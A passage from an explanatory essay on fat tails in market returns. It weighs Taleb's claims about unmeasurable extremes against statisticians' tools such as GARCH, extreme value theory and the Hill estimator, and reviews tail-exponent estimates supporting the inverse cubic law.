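Every series is above the Gaussian benchmark, but the largest day supplied more than half the sum in only seven of them. Taleb exaggerates this in his popular account, *The Fourth Quadrant*, which lists sugar, the dollar–yen rate and American deposit rates among the series in which one day supplied 70 to 90 percent of the kurtosis. His table shows shares of 25 to 31 percent for these three.

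The same idea gives a general test, the maximum-to-sum ratio. For a chosen power p, one divides the largest value of |X|^p by the sum of all of them:

R = max |Xᵢ|^p / Σ |Xᵢ|^p.

If the draws are independent and the average of |X|^p is finite, R tends to zero as the data accumulate. In some 16,000 days of S&P 500 data, Taleb found no sign that R was approaching zero for p = 4. He concluded that the fourth moment (the average fourth power) is infinite, and therefore so is the kurtosis. He left open whether the third moment is finite.

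This is a serious problem for standard methods, because the kurtosis determines how far a sample variance is likely to be from the true variance. But it does not show that the tail cannot be measured. In long series of independent draws with an alpha of 3, the largest term would supply more than half the sum of fourth powers in about 30 percent of cases. Taleb found 16 percent, so his table looks much like what a power law with an alpha somewhat above 3 would produce. Taleb himself recommends estimating alpha first and calculating the mean from it, because this works better than averaging the data.

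Taleb's claim about longer intervals is weaker. He wrote that the tails seem to stay as fat from daily to monthly changes, but in his own table the kurtosis is lower for 66-day changes than for daily ones in 37 of the 43 series. He attributes this to the smaller number of long intervals, much as Mandelbrot did in answering Cootner. He may well be right, but if measured kurtosis is so unreliable, he cannot use it to show that tails stay fat either.

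### How much data an average needs

A sample average approaches the true mean more slowly when the distribution has fatter tails. For Gaussian data, the typical error shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For a stable law with an alpha between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only as N^(1/alpha − 1). If alpha is 1.5, the error shrinks as N^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as much data. If alpha is 1.25, halving the error takes 32 times as much.

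Taleb calculated how many draws from a symmetric stable law give an average as accurate as that of 30 draws from a Gaussian with the same scale parameter. He measured accuracy by the average absolute error.

| Alpha | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 30 |
| 1.75 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 567 |
| 1.25 | 574,634 |
| 1.125 | about 6 trillion |

For the alpha of 1.7 that Mandelbrot found in cotton prices, the same calculation gives about 100 draws, which is manageable. The number of draws becomes absurdly large only as alpha approaches 1.

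They also assume infinite variance, which most estimates for shares do not support. If alpha is 3, the average return converges at the ordinary rate, but the sample variance converges more slowly. Squared returns then have a tail exponent of 1.5, so the error of the sample variance shrinks only as N^(−1/3). An analyst with 40 years of data would need 320 years in total to halve that error.

Sample averages of losses and other one-sided quantities are usually too low, because a few enormous values pull up the true mean and most samples contain too few of them. Under the "80/20" rule, for example, a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. This corresponds to a power law with an alpha of about 1.15, and Taleb puts the share of observations below the true mean at 92 percent.

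### Small errors, and errors about errors

Nobody can count disasters that have not happened yet, so risk managers fit a curve to data from ordinary days and use it to estimate the chance of a disaster. Taleb (2010), in *Why Did The Crisis of 2008 Happen?*, warns that small errors in the inputs can lead them to understate the chance of a 12-standard-deviation event by a factor of close to a trillion. With a Gaussian, this happens if the true standard deviation is 27 percent larger than the estimate. The same error understates the chance of exceeding 2 standard deviations by a factor of only 2.5, and of exceeding 5 by a factor of about 140.

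The trillion figure is a better argument against the Gaussian, whose tail shrinks very quickly, than against measurement. Under a power law with an alpha of 3, a 27 percent error in the scale only doubles the chance of an extreme event, however remote the event is.

With a power law, the estimated chance of an extreme loss depends heavily on alpha. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance of a loss of 1 million, but one believes alpha is 2 and the other 3. They will disagree by a factor of 10 about a loss of 10 million and by a factor of 100 about a loss of 100 million. Taleb gathered more than 40,000 estimates of alpha from samples of economic variables and estimated their average error at more than 1. He showed that a smaller error than this can change the expected loss beyond a threshold more than tenfold. But his samples came from different variables, which may have different alphas,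 so some of the spread in the estimates may not be error. Kiriliouk and Zhou's two estimates for the S&P 500 alone differed by less than 0.2.

Taleb's most original argument is that a forecaster who allows for such errors should raise her estimate of the chance of extreme events. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb 2011) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a standard deviation at 1.5 but admits that it could equally well be 1.2 or 1.8. With a Gaussian, the chance of exceeding 6 is about 3 in 100,000 if the standard deviation is 1.5, almost zero if it is 1.2, and 43 in 100,000 if it is 1.8. The average of the last two is about 21 in 100,000, seven times the original estimate, because raising the standard deviation by 0.3 increases the chance far more than lowering it by 0.3 reduces it.

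Her 20 percent error rate is itself an estimate with its own error, and that error is also an estimate. Taleb calculated that five such layers, each with an error of 10 percent, make exceeding 3 standard deviations 2.7 times as likely, exceeding 5 standard deviations 146 times as likely, and exceeding 10 about a trillion times as likely. Each layer with an error rate of a multiplies the variance by 1 + a². If the error rate never shrinks, infinitely many layers produce an infinite variance, even though the forecaster started from a Gaussian. But if the rate starts at 20 percent and each layer's error is nine-tenths of the previous one, the variance rises by only about a quarter.

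Taleb suggests that the errors in forecasts do not shrink from one layer to the next. No data could settle this, since nobody can observe a thirtieth-order error. At a constant 10 percent, it takes 70 layers to double the variance, so infinite variance is a long way off in practice. But far fewer layers are enough for his argument. Two layers of 10 percent already make a 5-standard-deviation event about 16 times as likely, and few forecasters could honestly claim to know a standard deviation more precisely than that.

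### The fourth quadrant

This problem matters only for some decisions. Someone who bets a fixed sum on an election cares only about who wins, but an insurer also cares how large the claims are. Taleb calls the first kind of payoff simple and the second complex, and combines these two kinds of payoff with his two kinds of randomness.

| | Simple payoff: only whether it happens matters | Complex payoff: the size matters too |
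|---|---|---|
| **Mediocristan** | First quadrant: very safe to use statistics | Second quadrant: safe |
| **Extremistan** | Third quadrant: safe | Fourth quadrant: dangerous |

In the third quadrant, an unreliable estimate of the tail does little harm, because a fixed bet on whether a crash happens pays the same however deep the crash is. In the fourth, the outcome depends on the size of the largest events, and in Extremistan large events have no typical size. The number of years a person can expect to live shrinks with age, from about 10 for a woman of 79 to 4.7 for a woman of 90. In Taleb's 43 series, however, the average excess over a threshold grew as the threshold rose: price rises of more than 5 times the average daily move averaged 6.5 times it, and rises of more than 10 times averaged 13.9. The bank Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis before 2008 but still needed rescuing, because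 it had not foreseen how severe the crisis would be.

Decision-makers can often change the payoff, though not the distribution, so Taleb advises them to leave the fourth quadrant by limiting how much an extreme event can affect them. If both losses and gains are capped, the payoff has a finite mean and variance, whatever the tail of the underlying quantity.

He also recommends redundancy, meaning spare capacity that looks wasteful until something goes wrong, such as a second kidney or a bank's idle capital. Debt, by contrast, increases profits in ordinary times, but a loss larger than the borrower allowed for can bankrupt the business before prices recover.

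Taleb proposes that investors use a "barbell", with most of their money in something very safe, such as Treasury bills, and a small part in something very risky. An investor with 90 percent in bills can lose at most 10 percent of the total on the rest, and can know this without estimating a tail. A portfolio of moderately risky assets could have the same variance and lose everything.

The barbell limits losses only if the safe part is safe. German hyperinflation, one of Taleb's examples of wild randomness, would have destroyed the supposedly safe 90 percent. Even with losses capped, whether the risky part is worth buying depends on its price, and the same is true of funds that offer protection against crashes. Some institutions can also cap each loss without capping the total. Taleb concedes that an insurer with a limit on every claim may still face so many claims at once that the limits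 hardly help.

### Why an unknowable tail could still be underestimated

Taleb says that nobody can know the probability of the rarest events and also that people underestimate it. These claims seem to conflict, because someone who does not know a probability has no obvious basis for calling an estimate of it too low.

Taleb claims that uncertainty raises the expected probability, as in the example with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.8. He denies that the true probability must be higher than the estimate. His claim is mathematically correct for small symmetric errors in the standard deviation of a Gaussian, at any level more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. But it is a criticism only of forecasters who leave out their own uncertainty, and it assumes that their central estimate is about right. A risk manager who took her standard deviation from the worst months of 2008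 might overestimate the probability of extreme events even if she ignored all possible error in that figure.

Taleb's second reason is that most samples from a fat-tailed process contain no disaster, so the past looks safer than the process is. Survivorship makes this worse, because only banks that have not been destroyed by an extreme loss go on reporting results. Taleb also points out that a manager who collects a bonus every year gains from taking risks that cause losses only once in many years.

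He also argues that people can sometimes tell that a remote event is underpriced without knowing its exact value. If an insurer prices a flood as a once-in-10,000-years event, a buyer who is confident that it comes at least once in 1,000 years knows enough to buy. This is a good answer, but it gives up the strongest form of his claim, because a lower bound on the chance of a flood is knowledge about the tail. Taleb can defend the weaker claim that people often know a risk exceeds some level without knowing by how much. Whether markets or ordinary people actually put the risk below that level is an empirical question, which he cannot settle with mathematics.

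### Whether anything could count against him

Taleb's definition of a Black Swan depends on the observer, because an event can surprise one person and not another. The turkey's death is a Black Swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, and the attacks of 11 September surprised their victims but not the terrorists. A large price fall may be a Black Swan to someone using a Gaussian but only a "Grey Swan", a rare event the model allows for, to someone using a power law. He therefore thinks an objective probability model of Black Swans would defeat the purpose. He did not consider the banking collapse that began in 2007 a Black Swan for anyone who had looked closely at the forecasting methods.

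The definition is coherent, but it makes sweeping statements about Black Swans hard to test unless the writer specifies whose expectations count, because almost every disaster surprised some people but not others. Taleb does specify this when he writes that no official forecast came close to the outcome of the 2007 crisis, which readers can check against the forecasts.

Taleb's view of evidence is deliberately one-sided. An event of 20 standard deviations refutes thin tails, but a long calm does not refute fat ones, because a fat-tailed process is calm most of the time. His example is Argentina's stock market, whose tails looked much fatter after a single day, 12 August 2019, than all the earlier data had suggested. He compares his reasoning to that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a theory but never prove it. The comparison is only partly right, because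 Popper also wanted theories to rule out some possible observations. The claim that "a Black Swan may be coming" rules out none, since a crash supports it and a quiet decade does not count against it.

Data could prove his narrower claims wrong. If the largest daily move in 40 years had supplied only 0.6 percent of the sum of fourth powers in most of the 43 series, that would have been strong evidence against his account of markets. He also doesn't treat every quantity as a possible member of Extremistan. He is certain that nobody will ever meet a person 200 miles tall, because everyone is born to a mother of limited size. He allows an exception to his one-sided rule when people understand a process very well, so a good theory of what limits an event can justify confidence that no amount of data from calm periods could.

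## The statisticians' reply: extremes can be modelled

Many statisticians accept that market prices have fat tails but argue that statistics can still model extremes. Some model volatility, treating price changes as Gaussian with a variance that changes over time, which produces fat tails. Others fit a curve only to the largest observations.

### Fat tails from Gaussian changes

Suppose that price changes are Gaussian every day, but that their variance is 0.5 on nine days out of ten and 5.5 on the tenth. The average variance is 1, so the long-run standard deviation is also 1. On a calm day, a fall of 5 or more is practically impossible. On a turbulent day, it is only 2.1 standard deviations for that day and has a probability of about 1.65 percent. Such falls therefore come about once in 600 trading days, or 2.4 years. Under a single Gaussian with the same variance, they would come about once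 in 14,000 years.

If V is the variance on a given day, the kurtosis of the mixture is

kurtosis = 3 × (1 + Var(V) / E(V)²),

where E(V) is the average of V and Var(V) is its variance. Any variation in V raises the kurtosis above 3, and in this example it is 9.75.

The wait of 2.4 years almost matches the 2.5 years for a Student t with an alpha of 3. But falls of 10 standard deviations come only once in about 4,000 years under the mixture, against once in 19 years under the Student t. Because the mixture has only two levels of variance, its far tail still shrinks as fast as a Gaussian's. For a mixture to have a power-law tail with an exponent of alpha, its variance must have a power-law tail with an exponent of alpha/2. The Student t is such a mixture.

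### Clark's clock

Mandelbrot had explained fat tails in cotton prices by assuming that the individual effects behind a price change have infinite variance. Clark (1971), in *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices* (final version in *Econometrica*, 1973), proposed that each effect has finite variance but that their number differs from day to day. People trade little and the price hardly moves until news upsets their expectations, when they trade a lot and the price moves much faster. A day's price change is the sum of a random number of small changes, so the ordinary central limit theorem, which assumes a fixed number, no longer implies a Gaussian distribution.

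In Clark's model, prices follow a clock that advances by a random amount each day, much like the trading time in Mandelbrot's later multifractal model. If the clock's average advance is finite and the small price changes have finite variance, daily price changes also have finite variance. Gaussian changes on a random clock can also produce a stable law, but only if the clock's average advance is infinite. This turned the dispute over infinite variance into a question about trading activity, which Clark could measure by volume.

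He used two series of 1,000 daily changes in cotton futures, one from 1947–50 and one from 1951–55, with kurtoses of 19 and 20. He sorted the days in each series by trading volume and divided them into twenty groups of 50. In 29 of the 40 groups, the kurtosis was within two standard errors of 3, the Gaussian value. But groups this small tend to have a lower kurtosis anyway, as Mandelbrot had told Cootner, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

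Clark then avoided the problem by keeping all 1,000 days together. He estimated how the variance rises with volume and divided each price change by the standard deviation that the day's volume implied. The kurtosis was now between 4.2 and 4.6, depending on the series and the curve he used for volume. Volume was roughly lognormal, so its mean was finite.

He also compared the two theories directly by giving 25 versions of the stable law and 25 versions of his own model the same prior probability, then updating on the data. The stable laws ended up with a combined probability of about 1 in a million for the first series and 7 in 10,000 for the second. The largest moves were too large for a Gaussian but not large enough for a stable law. A second test rejected neither model, but that test is insensitive to the tails.

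The exchange's limit on daily price moves could have biased this comparison. Cotton could not move more than 2 cents in a day, about 8 standard deviations on average, and moves that large or larger would have favoured a stable law. Clark checked ten contracts, and prices reached the limit only three times. His best-fitting stable law for the first series implies about eight such moves per 1,000 days, so prices should have reached the limit on those contracts at least ten times. The limit therefore does not explain the stable law's worse fit, at least for cotton futures in these years.

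### GARCH

Clark's model explains a large price change by the volume on the same day, which nobody knows in advance. In 1982 the economist Robert Engle proposed ARCH, a model that forecasts a day's variance from the squares of recent price changes. Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986 by adding the previous day's variance. The simplest version of his model, GARCH(1,1), is

σ²ₜ = ω + a·e²ₜ₋₁ + b·σ²ₜ₋₁, with eₜ = σₜ·zₜ.

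Here σ²ₜ is the variance on day t, and eₜ is the shock, which is the day's return minus its expected value. The zₜ are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and the researcher estimates the constants ω, a and b.

For the S&P 500 from 1961 to 2022, Kiriliouk and Zhou estimated ω at 0.011, a at 0.099 and b at 0.894, with returns in percent. Suppose that yesterday's standard deviation was 1 percent and that the index fell 5 percent more than expected. Today's variance is then

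0.011 + 0.099 × 25 + 0.894 × 1 = 3.38,

and the standard deviation is 1.84 percent. If yesterday's shock had been zero, the standard deviation would have slipped to 0.95 percent. The effect of a shock fades slowly, because the expected gap between the variance and its long-run level shrinks by a factor of only a + b = 0.993 a day. It takes about 100 trading days to halve.

This helps to explain how a bank could see several enormous moves in a row. If the zₜ are Gaussian, the chance of a 5 percent fall was about 1 in 3.5 million yesterday but is about 1 in 300 today. But the model doesn't explain the first fall, which was still a 5-sigma event when it happened. To explain that, the zₜ need fat tails too, and in the S&P 500 they seem to have them. When Kiriliouk and Zhou divided each day's shock by its estimated standard deviation, the results had an alpha of about 4, compared with about 3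 for the raw returns.

GARCH can produce a power-law tail even from Gaussian zₜ. Apart from the small constant ω, each day's variance is the previous day's multiplied by a·z² + b. This factor is usually below 1, but a run of large shocks can multiply the variance many times over. The tail exponent is the positive alpha that solves

E[(a·z² + b)^(alpha/2)] = 1.

For the S&P 500 estimates, alpha is about 3.5, so the variance is finite and the kurtosis infinite. Alpha is exactly 2 when a + b equals 1. If the sum is somewhat larger, alpha falls below 2 and the variance is infinite, though the process can still be stationary. An estimated sum of 0.993 is so close to 1 that GARCH alone hardly settles the argument against Mandelbrot.

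The model reproduces volatility clustering well. Kiriliouk and Zhou measured clustering with the extremal index, which is 1 if extremes occur independently and about one-fifth if they arrive in clusters of five. They found 0.198 for losses on the S&P 500 and an average of 0.212 in data they simulated from the fitted model. When they kept only every fifth day of the real data, the extremes were still not independent. When they filtered the returns with GARCH, the extremes became independent, as far as their estimates could show.

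### The generalised Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory requires no explanation of why a tail is fat. The statistician chooses a high threshold u and studies only the amounts by which observations exceed it. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan (in 1974) and James Pickands (in 1975) proved that, for nearly all the distributions in common use, these excesses approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution:

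P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + xi·y/β)^(−1/xi).

The number β sets the scale. The shape parameter, xi, is 1/alpha for a power law. For the Gaussian and the lognormal, xi is 0 and the formula becomes e^(−y/β). If xi is negative, the quantity has an upper limit.

Like the central limit theorem for sums, the theorem lets a statistician model extremes without knowing the original distribution. For a pure power law, the result is exact. Dividing the chance of exceeding u + y by the chance of exceeding u gives (1 + y/u)^(−alpha), which is a generalised Pareto with xi = 1/alpha and β = u/alpha.

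But the theorem describes a limit and does not specify how high the threshold u must be in practice. Ordinary observations bias the estimate if the threshold is too low, and too few observations remain for a reliable one if it is too high. Statisticians usually estimate alpha at many thresholds and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

The most common estimator of alpha is Bruce Hill's, from 1975. It uses the k largest observations, X₁ to Xₖ, and takes the next largest as the threshold u:

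1/alpha = (1/k) · Σ ln(Xᵢ/u).

The formula works because the logarithms average 1/alpha when the tail above u is a power law. For independent draws, the standard error is roughly alpha/√k.

### From ten losses to a rare one

An invented record of 1,000 trading days has ten losses above a threshold of 2 percent: 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.8 percent. The logarithms of their ratios to 2 add up to 3.35, so the average is 0.335 and alpha, its reciprocal, is about 3.

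One day in 100 had a loss above 2 percent. A loss of 10 percent is five times the threshold, so its estimated chance is

0.01 × 5^(−3) = 0.00008,

or one day in 12,500. That is once in 50 years, from a record of only four years that contains no loss above 4.8 percent.

With ten independent exceedances from an exact power law, the 95 percent interval for alpha runs from about 1.4 to 5.1. A 10 percent loss comes once in 4 years at the lower end and once in about 1,500 years at the upper end. Even this wide range leaves out the uncertainty about the threshold and about the figure of one day in 100.

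A long record makes the tail much easier to estimate. For the S&P 500, Kiriliouk and Zhou estimated an alpha of 2.95 from the 250 largest losses with the Hill estimator, and 3.05 from the 1,000 largest with a version that corrects for bias. On one day in 100, the logarithmic loss exceeded 2.85 percent. A loss that comes once in 25,000 days, or about once a century, is 250 times rarer and should be 250^(1/2.95), or 6.5, times as large. That corresponds to a price fall of about 17 percent.

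Extreme losses come in clusters of about five, so the 250 losses may contain no more information than 50 independent ones. A rough allowance for this clustering gives a 95 percent range of 12 to 32 percent for this fall, compared with 14 to 21 percent if all 250 losses were independent. The wider range is imprecise but still useful to a bank deciding how much capital to hold, and a Gaussian would make even a 12 percent fall practically impossible.

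### How the forecasts performed

Kiriliouk and Zhou tested such methods on data they had not used for fitting. They repeatedly used about eight years of returns to forecast the loss that the index should exceed on only 1 percent of days, then counted how often the actual loss was larger. A correct forecast would be exceeded an average of 2.5 times in 250 days.

| | Ignoring current volatility | Adjusting for volatility with GARCH |
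|---|---|---|
| Average exceedances in 250 days | 3.6 to 3.9 | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| Most exceedances in 250 days | 29 | 10 |
| 250-day windows in which a test rejected the forecasts | 17 to 18% | 2 to 6% |
| 2,000-day windows in which a test rejected the forecasts | 57 to 69% | 5 to 16% |

The ranges cover three methods of estimating the threshold. Two use extreme value theory, and the third takes the threshold directly from past data. A correct method should fail the test in about 5 percent of windows.

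This is good evidence that statisticians can forecast the risk of a large loss one day ahead. Most of the accuracy comes from using GARCH to adjust for current volatility, because with that adjustment the simple method did almost as well as extreme value theory over 250 days. Extreme value theory made a clearer difference over 2,000 days, where only GARCH combined with the bias-corrected Hill estimator kept its failure rate near 5 percent. But these losses happen two or three times a year, and Taleb's claim that nobody can measure the risk is about much rarer ones. No one can run this test on losses that happen once a century, because there are too few of them.

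Kiriliouk and Zhou attribute the high failure rates over 2,000 days to changes in the market. This explanation gives more support to Taleb's warning that the rules may change than to his claim that nobody can measure a tail even when the rules stay fixed.

### The exchange of 2007 and 2008

Statisticians had developed nearly all of these methods before Taleb published *The Black Swan*, and some said so. Gelman (2007), in *Thoughts inspired by Nassim Taleb's 'Fooled by Randomness' and 'The Black Swan'*, wrote that Taleb's models were familiar to statisticians, who knew they could model outliers with the Student t distribution. He found the books interesting because they connected statistical ideas to the rest of life. He also admitted on his blog that his own two textbooks were almost entirely about "white swans", but argued that statisticians discover where a model fails by fitting it.

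*The American Statistician* devoted several articles to the book in August 2007, and MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan* reprints extracts. The journal's editors, Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, recommended the book for its ideas but not for its accuracy. They accused Taleb of breaking his own rule about induction by concluding that all statisticians ignored outliers after meeting a few who did. Aaron Brown, a risk manager and a friend of Taleb's, thought he was "maybe 20 percent wrong", but on matters central to statistical practice. He wrote that the book contained little new to statisticians and showed ignorance of entire subfields.

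The complaint that statisticians already knew all this is about who deserves credit. It does not answer Taleb's criticism of banks, because a bank that uses a Gaussian is no safer when statisticians know better. The claim that the tools work is the one that matters. Its later defenders include Downey (2023), who argues in *Taming Black Swans* that statisticians can identify long-tailed distributions, estimate their parameters and make better predictions about rare events. Whether they can depends on the quantity being predicted and on how far the prediction goes beyond the data.

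Robert Lund, who reviewed the book for the journal, agreed that extremes often matter more than averages. He saw that Taleb worried less about faulty methods than about events missing from the data. Taleb's example was a casino whose largest losses had nothing to do with gambling; one came from the kidnapping of the owner's daughter. Lund asked what the model was supposed to describe and what the data represented. This is a fair defence of the statistician, since a model of gambling losses can be correct and still omit kidnappings. But it doesn't help the owner much if he used the model as a guide to all the casino's major risks.

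Taleb's reply in the same issue, *Black Swans and the Domains of Statistics*, was milder than the book. He wrote that he was criticising statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances. He praised its success in dealing with measurement errors, gambling, thermodynamics and psychology experiments, where an outlier counts as one more observation. He himself worked with derivatives, contracts whose value can depend on the square or cube of a random quantity, so a small error in estimating the tail becomes a large error in the price.

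The two sides met in August 2008 at an American Statistical Association panel on Black Swans in Denver. Cook reported in *Black swan talk* that Taleb was far more subdued there than in print. Taleb argued that success in predicting fairly rare events makes people trust predictions about much rarer ones. He compared this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets the undergrowth build up for an enormous one. He advised capping losses, as he also does for the fourth quadrant.

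The statisticians in Denver blamed people in other fields who take methods from textbooks without understanding them. Taleb largely agreed in his account of the meeting, and included regulators and risk managers among those at fault. Briggs, in *The limits of statistics*, thought his fellow statisticians deserved more of the blame, because they still taught rough approximations that made sense only before computers. But he also thought Taleb relied too much on power laws, which people often see where there are none.

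### How well the data fix the threshold and the exponent

Taleb uses power laws himself, so his answer to extreme value theory is that the data determine both the threshold and alpha poorly.

This objection is entirely right for the invented record of ten losses, but only partly right for daily returns on the S&P 500. In the S&P 500 data, the estimates of alpha range from 2.7 to 3.05 across thresholds that keep between 50 and 1,000 losses, so the choice of threshold matters little.

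It also gets stronger the further one extrapolates, because a small error in alpha then changes the estimate a great deal. A share index can't fall by a hundred times a threshold of 3 percent, but an insurance claim or the death toll of a war can exceed a threshold by a much larger multiple.

Some statisticians have reached conclusions close to Taleb's. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the chance that the sum of n independent amounts exceeds a very high level, when there are no data beyond some point. If the amounts have thin tails, such a sum usually comes from many amounts that are each a little larger than normal, so the missing data hardly matter as long as the available data extend to a level that grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. If the amounts follow a power law, the sum usually comes from a single huge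 amount, and an estimate based on data that stop well short of that amount misses nearly all of the true probability.

They also tested the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the observed data many times. With fat tails, it vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the sample was about the size in which one rare event would be expected. Fitting the tail with extreme value theory helped but sometimes added bias, because real tails rarely follow a generalised Pareto curve exactly. The estimated shape parameter reliably indicated when the bootstrap was likely to understate the uncertainty, so an analyst can use it to tell when more data are needed.

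## How fat the tails of market prices are

Mandelbrot put the tail exponent (alpha) of price changes below 2, which implies infinite variance, whereas most later estimates for shares are close to 3. But a small sample from a stable law can give an estimate above 2 even when the true value is below 2. Researchers in the 1970s therefore relied on another test, which compares returns over short and long intervals.

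### Adding up returns

If daily returns are independent and have a power-law tail, the chance that the return over T days exceeds a very high level is about T times the chance for a single day, as in Mandelbrot's check on cotton prices. This holds for any tail exponent alpha, so monthly returns have the same exponent as daily ones far enough out in the tail.

The difference appears when one measures each return against the typical spread for its interval. If alpha is below 2, the spread grows as T^(1/alpha). Moving the threshold out by that factor cuts the daily chance by T, and there are T days on which the move could happen:

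T × (T^(1/alpha))^(−alpha) = 1.

Moves that are extreme relative to the spread are therefore equally common at every interval. If alpha is above 2, the spread grows as √T, and the same calculation shows that the frequency of these moves changes by a factor of T^(1 − alpha/2). With an alpha of 3, this factor is 1/√T, so moves beyond a given high number of standard deviations are only about a tenth as common among 100-day returns as among daily ones. Monthly returns thus look like enlarged daily returns under a stable law, but more Gaussian than daily returns if the variance is finite.

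Mandelbrot answered that returns are not independent. Volatility clustering slows the approach to the Gaussian, but it does not normally make returns with infinite variance approach it. In a GARCH model with a tail exponent alpha below 2, for example, returns over long intervals approach a stable law with the same alpha. If real returns approach the Gaussian instead, infinite variance is hard to defend even without assuming independence.

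Kurtosis is a poor basis for this comparison because it tends to be low in small samples. Percentiles largely avoid the problem. In a Gaussian, the level that 1 percent of returns exceed is 3.4 times as far from the middle as the level that 25 percent exceed. For a Student t with an alpha of 3, the ratio is 5.9. As returns are measured over longer intervals, the ratio stays the same under a stable law but falls towards 3.4 if the variance is finite.

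Signs of this drift appeared before Mandelbrot published his theory. Fama noted in 1963 that Maurice Kendall had found weekly changes in Chicago wheat and British share prices to be approximately Gaussian, and that another researcher had reported similar results for weekly changes in New York share prices. In 1972 Officer compared different intervals directly and found thinner tails over longer ones. He also found that the standard deviation behaved well as a measure of spread, which it should not do if the variance is infinite.

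In 1974 Robert Blattberg and Nicholas Gonedes found that the Student t distribution described the daily returns of shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average better than stable laws did. As long as its alpha exceeds 2, the Student t also implies that returns over longer intervals approach the Gaussian, so one model could account for both the daily and the monthly data.

*Further Results on Asymmetric Stable Distributions of Stock Price Changes* (1976) instead concluded that daily returns follow a non-Gaussian stable law and that risk estimates based on standard deviations are useless. It examined 200 shares, transforming the samples to make them independent of one another. But a good fit to daily returns is weak evidence for a stable law, because a Student t distribution can fit them too. The difference between the two shows up in returns over longer intervals.

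Fama changed his mind for this reason. In his 1976 textbook *Foundations of Finance*, he cited Officer, Blattberg and Gonedes for the finding that monthly returns are closer to the Gaussian than daily ones, and treated the Gaussian as a good working approximation for monthly returns without having to assume that daily returns are Gaussian too.

The drift also appears in newer data. Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, used one-minute prices for 21 American shares, 15 Brazilian shares and a group of cryptocurrencies. They fitted a q-Gaussian, a curve from statistical physics that is the Student t under another name. A q of 1 gives the Gaussian, and for larger q

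alpha = (3 − q) / (q − 1).

For one-minute returns, q was between 1.50 and 1.56 in all three markets, which corresponds to an alpha of 2.6 to 3. For returns over around five days, q fell to about 1.40 for American shares and cryptocurrencies, an alpha of 4, and to 1.18 for Brazilian shares, an alpha of about 10. These alphas describe the shape of the whole curve more than its far tail, which is why they can rise as the interval lengthens.

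Some of the Brazilian change may come from the small sample. Boor and colleagues fitted q to averages of powers of the returns, which have the same weakness as kurtosis, and five years of prices contain only about 260 separate five-day returns. The American data cover 23 years and show a slower change in the same direction. These data and the drift that Safari and colleagues found in 150 years of prices make a stable law with infinite variance unlikely.

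### The inverse cubic law

Measuring alpha takes a great deal of data, which electronic trading records began to supply in the 1990s. In 1998 a group of physicists including Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and H. Eugene Stanley extracted 40 million price changes from a database of every trade on the three main American stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found an alpha of about 3.

In 1999, the group studied the S&P 500 using about a million one-minute records from 1984–96, 8,686 daily records from 1962–96 and 852 monthly records from 1926–96. Alpha was about 3 for intervals from one minute to four days. Daily records of the main Japanese and Hong Kong indexes gave similar results. Vasiliki Plerou and colleagues then studied individual companies, adding 35 million daily records for about 16,000 American companies. They again found an alpha of about 3, for intervals of up to about 16 days. Researchers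 call this pattern the inverse cubic law. It means that moves twice as large are eight times as rare, compared with about three times as rare under the alpha of 1.7 that Mandelbrot found for cotton.

These samples contain less information than their size suggests, because many shares fall on the same day and large moves come in clusters. More recent studies use different data and methods. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (Santos and Cajueiro, 2024) fits lines to the largest moves in ten years of the S&P 500. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues, 2026) uses only the days when the Dow's move set a record within the data or exceeded a set fraction of the record so far. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (Hashimoto, 2025) measures the tails of Japanese share returns to compare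 them with a simulated market.

| Source | Data | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Kiriliouk and Zhou | S&P 500, daily losses, 1961–2022 | 2.7 to 3.05 |
| Santos and Cajueiro | S&P 500, daily moves in either direction, 2014–24 | 2.5, rising to about 3 in the far tail |
| Alcalde and colleagues | Dow, daily moves in either direction, 1985–2025 | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Hashimoto | 18 Japanese shares, one-minute moves, 2015–21 | 2.95 |
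| Boor and colleagues | Cryptocurrencies, longer intervals, 2017–25 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| Boor and colleagues | American shares, overnight moves, 2003–25 | 2.1 |

All the estimates of alpha are above 2, but their margins of error also matter. For the 250 largest losses on the S&P 500, the 95 percent range is 2.6 to 3.3 if the losses are independent, and 2.1 to 3.8 after a rough allowance for clustering. The wider range only just excludes infinite variance, which requires an alpha of 2 or less.

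The Dow study's result agrees with the inverse cubic law, but it adds less to the earlier evidence than four decades of prices might suggest. Its three published ranges all exclude 2, and the narrowest runs from 2.8 to 3.8. The Dow fell 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987, and no later day has broken that record. When Alcalde and colleagues counted only moves of more than 60 percent of the current record, no later day qualified, so that estimate rests on less than three years of a 41-year series. Even at 40 percent, only a handful of later days qualified, all in 2008 and 2020. The method also assumes that returns are independent.

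The estimate closest to Mandelbrot's is for overnight returns, between one day's close and the next day's opening. Boor and colleagues found an average alpha of 2.13 for American shares, with a margin of 0.06. If that margin is the standard error across their 21 shares, as it is elsewhere in their paper, perhaps a third of the individual estimates were below 2. The q-Gaussian gave 2.65 for the same returns, so the result depends on the method. Still, infinite variance is a more serious possibility for overnight returns than for the daily returns of an index. Overnight jumps are also the ones that Mandelbrot warned would defeat a stop-loss order, because nobody can sell at the intermediate prices while the exchange is closed.

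### Finite variance, infinite kurtosis

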